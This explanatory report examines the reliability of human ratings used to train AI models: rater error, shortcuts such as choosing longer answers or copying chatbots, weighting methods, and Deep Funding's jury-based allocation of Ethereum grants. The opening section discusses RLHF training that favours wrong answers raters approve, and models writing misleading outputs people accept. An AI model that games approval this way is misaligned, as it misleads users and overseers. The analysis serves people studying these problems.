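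The study is now weak evidence about how often normal RLHF produces misleading outputs. Its measurements of human error are more reliable, because people did read those outputs and accept wrong ones, regardless of why the model wrote them. Even before RLHF, raters gave the wrong verdict on more than 40% of reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, and a $1.50 bonus for a correct verdict does not enable them to read it in three.

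The general argument also holds, and the reviewers accept it. If training rewards approval and raters approve certain wrong answers, training will favour those answers. The strength of the effect depends on training details, such as whether the reward model has the information needed to detect a false claim.

### Opinions that raters do not hold

A reading question has a right answer, but an employer who asks whether a reply is tactful or harmful often wants the rater's own opinion, and she may not have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a finding from survey research to this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers that had little relation to each other. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.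 In other cases people care about the subject but construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They found 44 cases in which a rater scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The classification rests on their own reading of each case. They also selected only inconsistent ratings, so the counts do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

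Ghafouri and colleagues take their evidence on harm from a different collection, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 possible chatbot requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). Two of the requests asked in different words for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

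To find out whether unsteady raters change the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of her scores in random sets of the same size

A low ratio means that a rater scores requests on the same theme similarly. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the other raters' scores. The main claim is that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

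The detailed results support smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves of the group, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6. To label requests, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it on 11 (7.3%). These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure is probably the sum of the two comparisons. Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline requests, on which a small shift in scores can flip a label, so a more typical set would probably show fewer flips.

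A high ratio may mean that a rater is discerning. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods has widely spread scores within the theme, while one who gives both 90 looks more consistent. Filtering by this ratio could remove some of the better raters, and it may also change whose views count. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, which may reflect a real difference of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

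Showing raters the same item twice is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a job that costs $5,000. Under a fixed budget, the employer has to give up 500 new ratings. Repeats also fail to catch raters who understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each can still answer consistently.

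Raters who have no opinion could earn a bonus for consistency without forming one, by remembering what they said before or by adopting a simple rule. An "unsure" option would at least let them report that they have no preference, if the employer does not count that answer against them.

A 2026 proposal adds stress as another possible source of instability. After hours of distressing material, raters might prefer different replies from those they preferred at the start of the day. If a whole team works under the same conditions, their preferences might all shift in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the error. Nobody has yet shown that this happens. The proposal consists of a hypothesis, five predictions and an audit procedure for testing them.

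### What one contribution is worth

Jurors who divide an allocation pool often have to judge how much each project adds to something larger. The marginal contribution of a part is the value of the whole with that part, minus its value without it. If v(S) is the value of a set of parts S, then

marginal contribution of A to S = v(S with A) − v(S)

The answer depends on what is already in S. In an invented example, a software system has a quality score of 70. Adding library A or library B alone would raise it to 80, and adding both would raise it to only 81, because they fix the same weakness. Each library is worth 10 points if the developers add it first and 1 point if they add it second.

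In 1953 the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit in such cases. A part's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Each library adds 10 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 points. The two values add up to 11, the full improvement from 70 to 81. Crediting both libraries as if they came first would give a total of 20 points, and crediting both as if they came last would give 2.

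The choice of method can greatly change how much money each library receives. Suppose a third library, C, adds 5 points whatever else is present, and a fund divides $16,000 among the three in proportion to their contributions.

| How jurors judge each library | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if it came first | $6,400 | $6,400 | $3,200 |
| As if it came last | $2,286 | $2,286 | $11,429 |
| By Shapley value | $5,500 | $5,500 | $5,000 |

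Three honest jurors could propose these three divisions without misjudging how well the libraries work, because each would be answering a different question. Paying them to study the code for longer would not bring their answers closer together, but instructions that specify which question to answer might.

Inspecting one part by itself can also mislead jurors. If A and B were useless alone but together raised the score from 70 to 81, each would add nothing if added first and 11 points if added last. Each part's Shapley value would again be 5.5. A juror who tried A without B would see no benefit and might give A nothing.

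Even a juror who knows the Shapley formula can seldom apply it. She would need the value of every combination of parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Three libraries have eight combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Sampling some of the orders in which the parts could be added reduces the work, but most of the combinations are systems that nobody has built, so she would still have to guess how well they would perform.

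The same problem arises if an employer tries to avoid judging individual grades by paying raters later, according to how much their grades improved the trained model. Suppose two raters grade the same comparisons equally well, and either rater's grades alone would raise a model's test score from 70 to 80, while both sets together would raise it to 81. If the employer credits them in order of arrival, the first earns ten times as much as the second for the same work. If it pays each rater for how far the score would fall without her grades, each is paid for only one point.

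Shapley values would treat the two raters equally, but the employer would have to train and test the model on each combination of their grades. With 50 raters there are more than a quadrillion combinations. Leaving out one rater at a time would take only 50 extra training runs, but the differences would probably be too small to detect. If the grades of all 50 together raise the score by 10 points, each rater adds 0.2 points on average. If repeating the same training run can move the score by half a point, the employer cannot tell a careful rater's effect from chance. Extra training runs also cost money that could pay for more grading.

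The raters would also bear considerable risk, because the model's improvement depends on its other training data and the developer's choices as well as on their grades. To reward good grading promptly, an employer needs a measure available when the grades arrive, such as agreement with known answers or with other raters.

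## Shortcuts raters take and what they do to the averages

A rater who has not judged an item still has to submit a grade. She can pick at random, go by an obvious feature such as length, guess what her reviewer wants, or ask a chatbot. Random choices narrow the gap between the answers' average grades without reversing it. But when many raters use the same one of the other shortcuts, they make the same mistakes, and the worse answer can get the higher average.

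### Random choice, length and the reviewer's taste

Choosing at random saves the most effort. In the earlier example of a rater whose time is worth $20 an hour, clicking without reading saves almost all of the $2 worth of time that a careful comparison takes. It is also easy to detect, because the choices come quickly and match other raters' choices, and the rater's own earlier choices on repeated pairs, only about half the time. Always clicking the answer on the left is no more informative, and showing the rater the same pair in the opposite order reveals it.

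*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) is 404 Media's original account of the contractor who chose at random or picked the worst output. Deliberate sabotage saves no effort, because the rater first has to work out which output is worst, but it does twice the harm of guessing. If careful raters prefer answer A 60% of the time, one coin-flipper in a group of 100 lowers A's expected share by 0.1 percentage points, and one saboteur lowers it by 0.2. International Business Times quotes the contractor as doubting that one person mattered much among hundreds of raters, and the arithmetic supports that for a single rater.

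Raters can pick the longer answer at a glance. Longer answers often do contain more, so this shortcut is right often enough to pass a casual check. A confident tone is another easy cue. Wen and colleagues paid raters to spot wrong answers, and the raters accepted more of them when the model's invented evidence was more convincing, even though they were trying to catch errors. A rater may therefore follow this cue without having decided to save effort. An employer can detect the length shortcut by comparing each rater's choices with the difference in word count, but confidence is harder to measure.

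A rater who guesses what the reviewer wants avoids rejected work and appeals. Her grades will agree with the reviewer's more often than with those of other careful raters, and they may change when the reviewer changes. She looks excellent in the employer's records. If a reviewer likes long answers, a whole team may learn to choose them, including raters who would otherwise have read both answers.

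### Why a shared shortcut does more damage than guessing

Suppose, in an invented example, that careful raters prefer a short answer A to a longer answer B 60% of the time. If a share s of raters takes a shortcut that picks A with probability r, then

A's measured share = (1 − s) × 60% + s × r

Raters who flip a coin have an r of 50%, and raters who always choose the longer answer have an r of zero. The table shows what happens when 30% of raters take each shortcut. Its last two columns give the chance that A wins a majority vote.

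| The other 30% of raters | A's share | Bradley–Terry gap | A wins among 11 raters | A wins among 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 60% | 0.41 | 75% | 98% |
| Flip coins | 57% | 0.28 | 68% | 92% |
| Choose the longer answer | 42% | −0.32 | 29% | 5% |

A still leads when some raters flip coins, and hiring more raters makes that lead clearer. But A loses if those raters go by length instead, and hiring more then makes the wrong result more certain. With 1,001 raters in that case, A would almost never win.

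Coin-flippers pull A's share towards 50% but cannot push it below. A shared shortcut has no such limit. If careful raters prefer A with probability p, a group that always chooses B reverses the result once its share of the raters exceeds

1 − 1/(2p)

This is about 17% when p is 60%, and 37.5% when p is 80%. Close comparisons are therefore the easiest to reverse.

The same shortcut also distorts comparisons in which the longer answer is better. If careful raters prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, adding the raters who go by length raises that to 72%, and the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0.41 to 0.94. The reward model then gives length too much weight in both kinds of comparison, and a model trained on its scores learns to write longer answers.

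An employer who knew how many raters took the shortcut, and which answer it favoured, could recover the true 60% by dividing the 42% share by the 70% of raters who were careful. The employer can't learn either fact from the votes on this one pair, because a group made up entirely of careful raters, 58% of whom prefer B, would produce the same votes.

### Contractors who let AI do the grading

Raters can use a chatbot to grade both open answers and simple choices, and to write the explanation that some projects require. Cox's report on contractors for several OpenAI projects draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous workers. Three of the workers interviewed had worked on OpenAI projects, and two of those three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Cox gives no rate, and the number of people caught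 is a poor guide to how many used AI without being caught.

A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they said was a letter terminating them over problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they needed "a little boost" and took no joy in the job. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

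Reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and work finished very quickly. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, on the grounds that these are unreliable. Reviewers also may not tell a rater what made them suspicious, which makes evasion harder but gives a wrongly accused rater little to respond to.

Research supports the distrust of detectors. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) applied one detection method to answers from before 2022, when few people had access to generative AI, and the method still flagged some as AI-written. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), a commercial detector gave a 0% likelihood of AI authorship to seven of the 49 answers that looked AI-written to the researchers, apparently because people had edited the text. Detectors also can't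 catch a rater who copies only a chatbot's choice of A or B, because there is no text to examine.

Some vendors monitor raters' screens. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells New Scientist's interviews with anonymous AI trainers. "Bob", who had used AI himself before he was promoted to catching others, described a tool that took screenshots at random moments and sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab. "Alice" thought that only the most careless get caught, and said that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts. For "Carol", the threat of removal encouraged the shortcut. Terrified of losing her income, she began by using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and later put everything through it.

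According to documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarised, contributors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes", and Scale AI still paid many of the contributors.

### How often paid workers use AI

The best measurements of AI use come from research platforms such as Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once. The share of such submissions did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February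 2026.

The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Leaving them out lowered the share of submissions that were AI-assisted from 1% to 0.4%. More than half of the assisted submissions included an answer from a fixed set of options, such as a choice or a rating. More than half also included AI content where the study asked for something personal or subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation. Developers want these kinds of answers from raters.

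Using ChatGPT barely raised the chance of going unpaid. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 where the instructions had banned AI, and researchers paid for all of them. ChatGPT use was somewhat more common in better-paid studies, so higher pay alone did not seem to discourage it.

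The 1% figure may be too low because the researchers did not collect histories from other AI services, which about three-quarters of the workers also used. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole because the sample did not include people who rarely use ChatGPT.

Rates of suspected AI use differ widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI or repeatedly pasted in outside text, which came to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

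Earlier estimates mostly fall between these two figures. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of workers on a large platform said they had used AI for open-ended answers. A study by Prolific suggested that AI agents had not overrun online surveys. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that the company had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test its checking tool.

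None of these figures measures commercial rating. A Prolific worker typically spends a few minutes on each study, while a contractor may grade similar conversations all day, which gives her more reason to automate the work. But contractors also face closer supervision and could lose a much better-paid job if caught.

Two of the signs employers look for to detect AI use may mislead them. Xu and Malkin expected suspected AI users to finish sooner, but these users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support treating speed as a warning sign. Only 67% of suspected users correctly answered a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, even though current chatbots answered it easily. Perhaps the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the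 rest.

Blocking one shortcut can lead people to another. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. They also found that 29.4% gave useless responses, such as "yes" to an open question. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that such restrictions reduce AI use without ending it. On Prolific, nobody was flagged for AI use in the group asked not to use it, compared with four people in the group that wasn't asked.

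### AI grades as a shared shortcut

People who consult the same few chatbots get similar answers. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, compared with only one of the other participants. Six of the 16 chose Alan Turing and five chose Leonardo da Vinci. The suspected AI users' written answers about drones and privacy were also more alike in meaning than those of the other participants.

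If 30% of raters ask a chatbot that prefers B, A's share falls from 60% to 42%, the same as when 30% choose by length. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, it would fall only to 59.4%, so the harm depends mainly on how common the practice is in a particular workforce.

A chatbot's grade may still be better than the one a rater would have given. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to improve reward models, checked several labelling methods against labels its own team had verified. On objective tasks, people working without AI matched the verified labels 81% of the time, compared with 87% for an AI model working under human guidance. On other tasks, the figures were 76% and 77%. A ban on AI therefore makes more sense for questions about people's preferences than for checking a calculation. These results may not apply to contractors who secretly paste in a chatbot's answer, because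 the model in the comparison had people guiding it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested what happens when people see an AI model's suggestions before labelling texts on subjective questions. The 410 participants worked no faster with the suggestions but often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. AI models then scored better when evaluated against these labels. The same could happen with grades of model outputs. If raters copy a chatbot's judgments, models whose outputs fit those judgments will appear to have improved.

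Checks based on agreement may reward raters for copying a chatbot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models agreed with human labellers about as well as the labellers agreed with one another. The 165 online workers recruited for the study agreed with those labellers less. If the same held for grading, an employer who ranked raters by agreement would place someone who copied a chatbot above an average rater who did her own work. Paying for agreement would then give the average rater a reason to copy too.

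### Giving reliable raters more weight

An employer can try to repair the average by counting some raters' votes for more than others'. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979, and it does not require any known answers:

1. Take the majority's choice on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by comparing her choices with the provisional answers.
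3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

In the simplest version, with two possible answers that are equally likely to be right, a rater who is right with probability q gets the weight

ln(q / (1 − q))

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One rater of the first kind therefore outweighs five of the second. A rater who flips a coin has a weight of zero. A saboteur who is wrong 90% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so the method reverses her votes, which then count as much as those of a rater who is right 90% of the time.

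The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can also correct for a rater who calls too many replies harmful. Later versions also estimate how hard each item is or how often each rater guesses.

All of this works only if the first provisional answers are mostly right. Suppose 11 raters compare pairs of outputs, and the longer output is better in half of the pairs. Eight careful raters pick the better output 90% of the time, and the other three always pick the longer one. The majority is right on about 98% of pairs. The three who go by length agree with the majority only about 52% of the time, so they receive almost no weight.

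Now suppose that six of the 11 raters always pick the longer output. They are the majority, so they match the provisional answers every time and appear perfect, while the five careful raters match them half the time and appear to be guessing. The method therefore gives the careful raters no weight, and its final answers are right on half the pairs.

A smaller group can decide the majority when careful raters disagree. In the 60–40 example, with many raters, the 30% who chose by length decided every majority, whether careful raters preferred the short answer or the long one. The method would again treat those 30% as perfect and everyone else as guessing.

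The employer needs information from outside the votes, such as items with known answers, or a good guess about what the shortcut is. If she suspects length, she can add it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(votes for M / votes for N) = quality gap + length effect

The length effect is added when M's answer is longer and subtracted when it is shorter. Suppose careful raters prefer model M's answers to model N's 60% of the time regardless of length, and 30% of raters always choose the longer answer. M then wins 42% of votes when its answers are shorter and 72% when they are longer. The two log-odds, −0.32 and 0.94, give a quality gap of 0.31 and a length effect of 0.63. The adjustment puts M ahead in both cases, but the estimated gap is still smaller than the true gap of 0.41 among careful raters.

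The calculation fails if M's answers are always shorter, because the employer then can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. It can also correct too much. Careful raters sometimes prefer a longer answer because it explains more, and the formula discounts that preference just as it discounts choosing the longer answer without reading.

### When the outlier is right to disagree

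Some employers remove raters instead of giving them less weight. Scale AI kept spreadsheets that marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Removing raters after they have done the work can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a comparison of how people and AI models interpret "they", discarded the answers of 23 of its 41 online workers for inattention and poor quality but still had to pay those workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Under a fixed task budget, an employer who discarded the same share would keep less than half the grades she had paid for.

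A more serious objection is that a filter may remove raters for having a different opinion. Liu and colleagues point out that preference grades, unlike image labels, typically have no true answer, so a method that treats the majority view as correct counts every honest minority view as an error.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters find a certain kind of joke harmless and 20 find it offensive. Such jokes make up 40% of the items, and the two groups agree about everything else, so the minority matches the majority on 60% of items. If the employer drops every rater who matches the majority less than 70% of the time, it removes all 20, and the remaining raters unanimously call the jokes harmless. Before the filter, the 80–20 split implied a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.39. Unanimous votes set no upper limit on the gap, so a reward model trained on them may score the jokes as if no one found them offensive.

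This may be acceptable if raters only extend the designers' judgement, but not if they represent the public. The loss can also affect people who know more about the harm in question, such as the raters with more experience of online toxicity in Li and colleagues' study.

Dissenting raters may agree with one another because they share a sincere view or because they share a shortcut. To tell which, an employer can check whether word count predicts their choices better than content does. If it does, the raters are probably not reading. Repeating items helps identify raters who click at random, although sincere raters with unstable preferences also contradict themselves. An employer who still cannot tell can keep the dissenting grades and train the reward model on the split, so that it learns that 20% of people object.

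## When grades divide a fixed sum: the Deep Funding juries

In an allocation pool, a distorted grade moves money from one maker to another. The fullest record of such a pool comes from Deep Funding, a series of experiments in paying for the free software behind Ethereum, a public computer network with its own currency.

Ethereum relies on thousands of software projects, far more than any expert could compare. Vitalik Buterin, one of its founders, suggested that AI models estimate what each project is worth while people check a sample. The organisers call this distilled human judgment. The same method would work for a teacher who has 1,000 assignments and time to grade 100. Several models grade all 1,000, and the model that comes closest to her grades on the 100 supplies the other 900. The models' builders don't know which assignments she will grade, so they have to try to get all of them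 right.

### From comparisons to payments

The trial run worked in four steps:

1. The organisers listed projects that matter to Ethereum and the outside software that each one uses, called its dependencies.
2. Model builders submitted weights, meaning a share of the credit for every project, with the shares adding up to 100%.
3. Jurors saw pairs of projects and said which was more valuable to Ethereum and by what factor.
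4. The organisers compared each model's weights with the jurors' answers and used the best model to divide the money.

Posts by builders in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a forum thread, give the scoring rule. If a juror says that A is worth r times as much as B, and a model gives them the weights w_A and w_B, then

error = [ln(w_A / w_B) − ln(r)]²

Suppose the juror's ratio of A to B is 5. A model that gives A 6% and B 3% has an error of 0.84. It would have no error if it gave B 1.2%.

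Jurors in the later round also judged a project's originality, which is the share of its value that comes from its own work. The organisers' update on that round, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, gives the example of a project with a 10% weight in a $350,000 pool, which would earn $35,000. If its originality were 80%, it would keep $28,000 and its dependencies would share $7,000. The questions about weight and originality both concern marginal contribution, but neither specifies the order in which jurors should count the parts.

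The sums changed from round to round. In an early contest, builders competed for $20,000 in prizes by predicting past grants. For the trial run, Deep Funding promised $170,000 to software projects on its project page. In their call for models, the organisers offered builders another $30,000, plus $20,000 for ideas that improved the contest. The next round was part of GG24, the twenty-fourth funding round of Gitcoin, which finances open-source software. It had $350,000 for projects, and *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the thread for that round, opened with an offer of $10,000 for builders' written explanations.

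According to the organisers' update, 30 models competed in the trial and the winner's weights divided funds among 45 projects. The update also calls GG24 the first round in which deep funding distributed money, so it is unclear how much the trial paid out. The jurors had no financial incentive in either round and, according to the update, gained only social recognition.

### What the first jurors agreed on

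Between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Thirty jurors compared 35 projects that serve Ethereum directly, such as the programs that run the network. All of these projects are important, so the differences between them are fairly small. The other 21 jurors compared dependencies, which range from essential code libraries to minor scripts.

Two jurors who judged the same pair of main projects chose the same one 63% of the time, based on 60 pairs. On the more varied dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time, based on only 28 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate for the main projects could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 74%, and the low end is barely better than chance.

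Under the simple model applied earlier to OpenAI's experts, 63% agreement would mean that each juror picks the better project about 75% of the time, and 89% agreement would mean about 94%. OpenAI's experts agreed 71% of the time after spending more than an hour on the average comparison. The Deep Funding jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on the main projects and 1.3 minutes on the dependencies.

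People involved in the design disagreed about how long jurors should think, suggesting anything from five seconds to ten minutes. The results gave no sign that longer thinking helped. On the main projects, the time a juror took did not correlate with the ratio she gave. When two jurors judged the same pair, the slower juror's answer did not differ from the faster one's in any consistent direction. On the dependencies, the slower juror typically gave a smaller ratio but rarely picked a different project from the faster one.

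This is weak evidence for telling jurors to hurry. Each time runs from one vote to the next, so it includes typing an explanation and any interruptions. Jurors also set their own pace and probably spent longest on the hardest pairs, which would hide any benefit from thinking longer. Nobody knew the right answers, so the data can't show whether slow jurors answered better, only whether they answered differently.

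### Large ratios and what may lie behind them

The ratios caused more trouble than the choices. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg, 2026) describes problems Niemerg found in the trial data before he joined the project and took over jury data collection. By his count, 45 jurors had made about 650 comparisons. (Other counts range from 611 to 700, depending on the dates and projects they cover.) The jurors' median ratio was 5, but when Niemerg calculated the single set of weights that best fitted all their answers, the median ratio between two projects was only 1.8. He concludes that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of about three, partly because they had nothing to show them what a reasonable ratio was. They also disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable.

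That disagreement might explain most of the gap. Suppose 70% of a large jury says that A is worth five times as much as B, and 30% says the reverse. Two jurors picked at random then disagree 42% of the time. A fit that minimises squared errors averages the logarithms of the ratios, which gives (0.7 − 0.3) × ln 5 = 0.64, or a ratio of 1.9. So even if every juror answers 5 without exaggerating, the fitted ratio can be close to Niemerg's 1.8.

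Asking one juror about three projects would be a better test. If she says A is worth five times B, and B five times C, she should say A is worth 25 times C. If she says A is worth only five times C, at least one of her ratios is wrong.

One juror gave a rating that looks extreme on any reading, valuing Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum applications, at 999 times Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. When Niemerg combined this rating with all the others, Solidity received about 25% of the funding. It would have done well in any case, since a builder who fitted weights to 374 of the trial comparisons gave it 10.5%. The app did not show the juror how the rating would affect the funding, so Niemerg could not tell whether the juror had intended the result.

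### Why an exaggerated ratio costs everyone else

If a rater gives one chatbot answer an inflated score out of ten, the other answers keep their scores. When the scores divide a fixed sum, the others lose, because each project's payment depends on its share of the total:

payment to A = pool × w_A / (sum of all weights)

In an invented example, ten projects share $100,000. Nine are equally valuable, and the table shows how the payments change with the ratio between project A's value and that of each of the other nine.

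| Ratio of A to each other project | A receives | Each of the other nine receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | $16,667 | $9,259 |
| 5 | $35,714 | $7,143 |
| 999 | $99,107 | $99 |

If the true ratio is 1.8 but the jury's answers put it at 5, each of the other nine loses 23% of its money, even though no juror changed their view of how those nine compare with one another.

Other jurors can limit the effect of an extreme rating if enough of them judge the same pair. Suppose ten jurors say that A is worth twice as much as B and an eleventh says 999 times. A squared-error fit puts the ratio at 3.5. In the trial, however, there were only 402 votes for 595 possible pairs of main projects, so most pairs had one vote or none. With so few votes per pair, the fit has to correct an extreme rating through indirect comparisons with other projects.

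A different formula, Huber loss, squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Beyond a chosen cut-off, making a rating more extreme does not increase its effect on the result. With a cut-off of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the eleventh juror moves the ratio only from 2 to 2.2. But Huber loss also gives the majority more influence when a jury is split. In the 70–30 example, it gives a ratio of 3.3, compared with 1.9 under squared error.

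Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta report in *Deep Funding* that the organisers used squared error for the contest between models and Huber loss for a parallel market. David Gasquez, who took part in both, argues in a critique also titled *Deep Funding* that the choice of loss function has a very large effect on payments. With Huber loss, the collection of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30% of the weight, more than jurors thought reasonable. The builder's squared-error fit gave it 16.8%. The difference is worth about $22,500 on a pool of $170,000, though some of it may come from comparisons that the builder's fit left out.

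A team from Bhutan that entered the trial contest scored jurors for consistency and tried leaving out the least consistent. Its predictions got worse, and the team suspected that it had too little data to discard any.

The organisers also considered asking jurors only which of two projects was better. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn such choices into weights. If 70% of jurors chose project A over project B, A would get about 2.3 times B's weight. That ratio measures how widely jurors agree, not how much better they think A is. The organisers kept asking for ratios for a different reason, their fear that simple choices would spread the money too evenly and so reward people for splitting one project into several.

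As an alternative, Gasquez suggests that jurors determine only the order of the projects and that a fixed scale set the payments. On one common scale, the second project gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much as the first, and so on. With 98 projects and $350,000, the first would receive about $67,700 and the last about $690. No juror could then send a quarter of the fund to one project by typing 999, but the organisers would have to decide in advance how unequal the payments should be.

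Models can also pick up jurors' large ratios. In the GG24 thread, one builder scored the 98 projects by hand and then adjusted how strongly the weights favoured the top scores. Each increase in concentration improved the result on the public leaderboard. At the last setting reported, Solidity had about 37% of the weight, or $129,500 of the $350,000. The builder took this to mean that jurors rated Solidity far above the other projects. It could also mean that jurors like big numbers, since a model scores better by matching the jurors' ratios in either case.

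### Summaries, suggestions and pre-filled weights

For GG24, Niemerg built a new app called Verdict and opened it in December 2025 to anyone with an ENS name, a readable label for an Ethereum account. Jurors chose the three projects they considered most valuable and received seven more at random. They then made ten comparisons and judged the originality of three projects. The organisers expected each question to take between 2 and 20 minutes, so a juror could need from 26 minutes to more than four hours to finish.

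Verdict showed jurors an AI-written summary of each project, a feature they praised more than any other. With these summaries, some jurors judged projects they might otherwise have skipped. The app also showed which project an AI model would choose, by what ratio and why. Niemerg wanted to give jurors a reference point they could accept or argue with.

The summaries and suggestions both drew on a ranking Gasquez had produced. Niemerg told the model that wrote the summaries how high each project ranked and gave it examples of how to describe projects at different levels. For the suggestions, he calculated a ratio from the ranking and told a model to depart from it less than 10% of the time, so the model's explanation mostly justified a number it had been given. A summary that agreed with a suggestion therefore gave the juror no independent evidence for it.

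Verdict went further with dependencies. During the trial, maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) had faced long lists that mixed vital libraries with trivial tools. Niemerg had an AI agent search the code to see which dependencies each project actually used, which cut the list from 13,099 project-dependency pairs to 5,314. A language model then compared the remaining dependencies, and Niemerg turned its answers into weights. Maintainers saw a table prefilled with these weights and changed those they disagreed with. They might correct four to seven entries instead of scanning 70 dependencies.

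Several maintainers said the AI had identified the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. But their agreement is weak evidence, because they were approving answers already in front of them.

Making the task easier did not attract many jurors. Although Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the network, both shared the launch announcement, Verdict had around 50 logins and 20 jurors who had finished after about three months. The trial had attracted 45 jurors, but over a longer period and with much personal persuasion. Most of the new data also came from people the organisers had contacted directly. Almost all the judgments about dependencies came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who led the programme, went through the app with a maintainer in person or on a call.

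Niemerg concludes that the main constraint was motivation rather than the interface. The pattern fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a call from Mehta gave people help as well as a reason to take part. Logging in was slow and sometimes failed, and several jurors worried that they should know all 98 projects before choosing any.

Offering payment to a random half of the invited jurors would have tested the idea directly. At $50 an hour, the median rate in the job-board figures for AI trainers, paying 20 jurors for four hours each would have cost $4,000. That is little more than 1% of the money their judgments were supposed to divide, although Ethereum experts might well ask for more.

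### Predicting jurors from the weights on their screens

The builders could also see the pre-filled weights. One of them, Anas, treated these weights as the best single predictor of the jurors' answers, explaining in the GG24 thread that most jurors probably edited only a few values. Blending in eight public signals, such as how many programmers two projects had in common, reduced the error by only about 12%.

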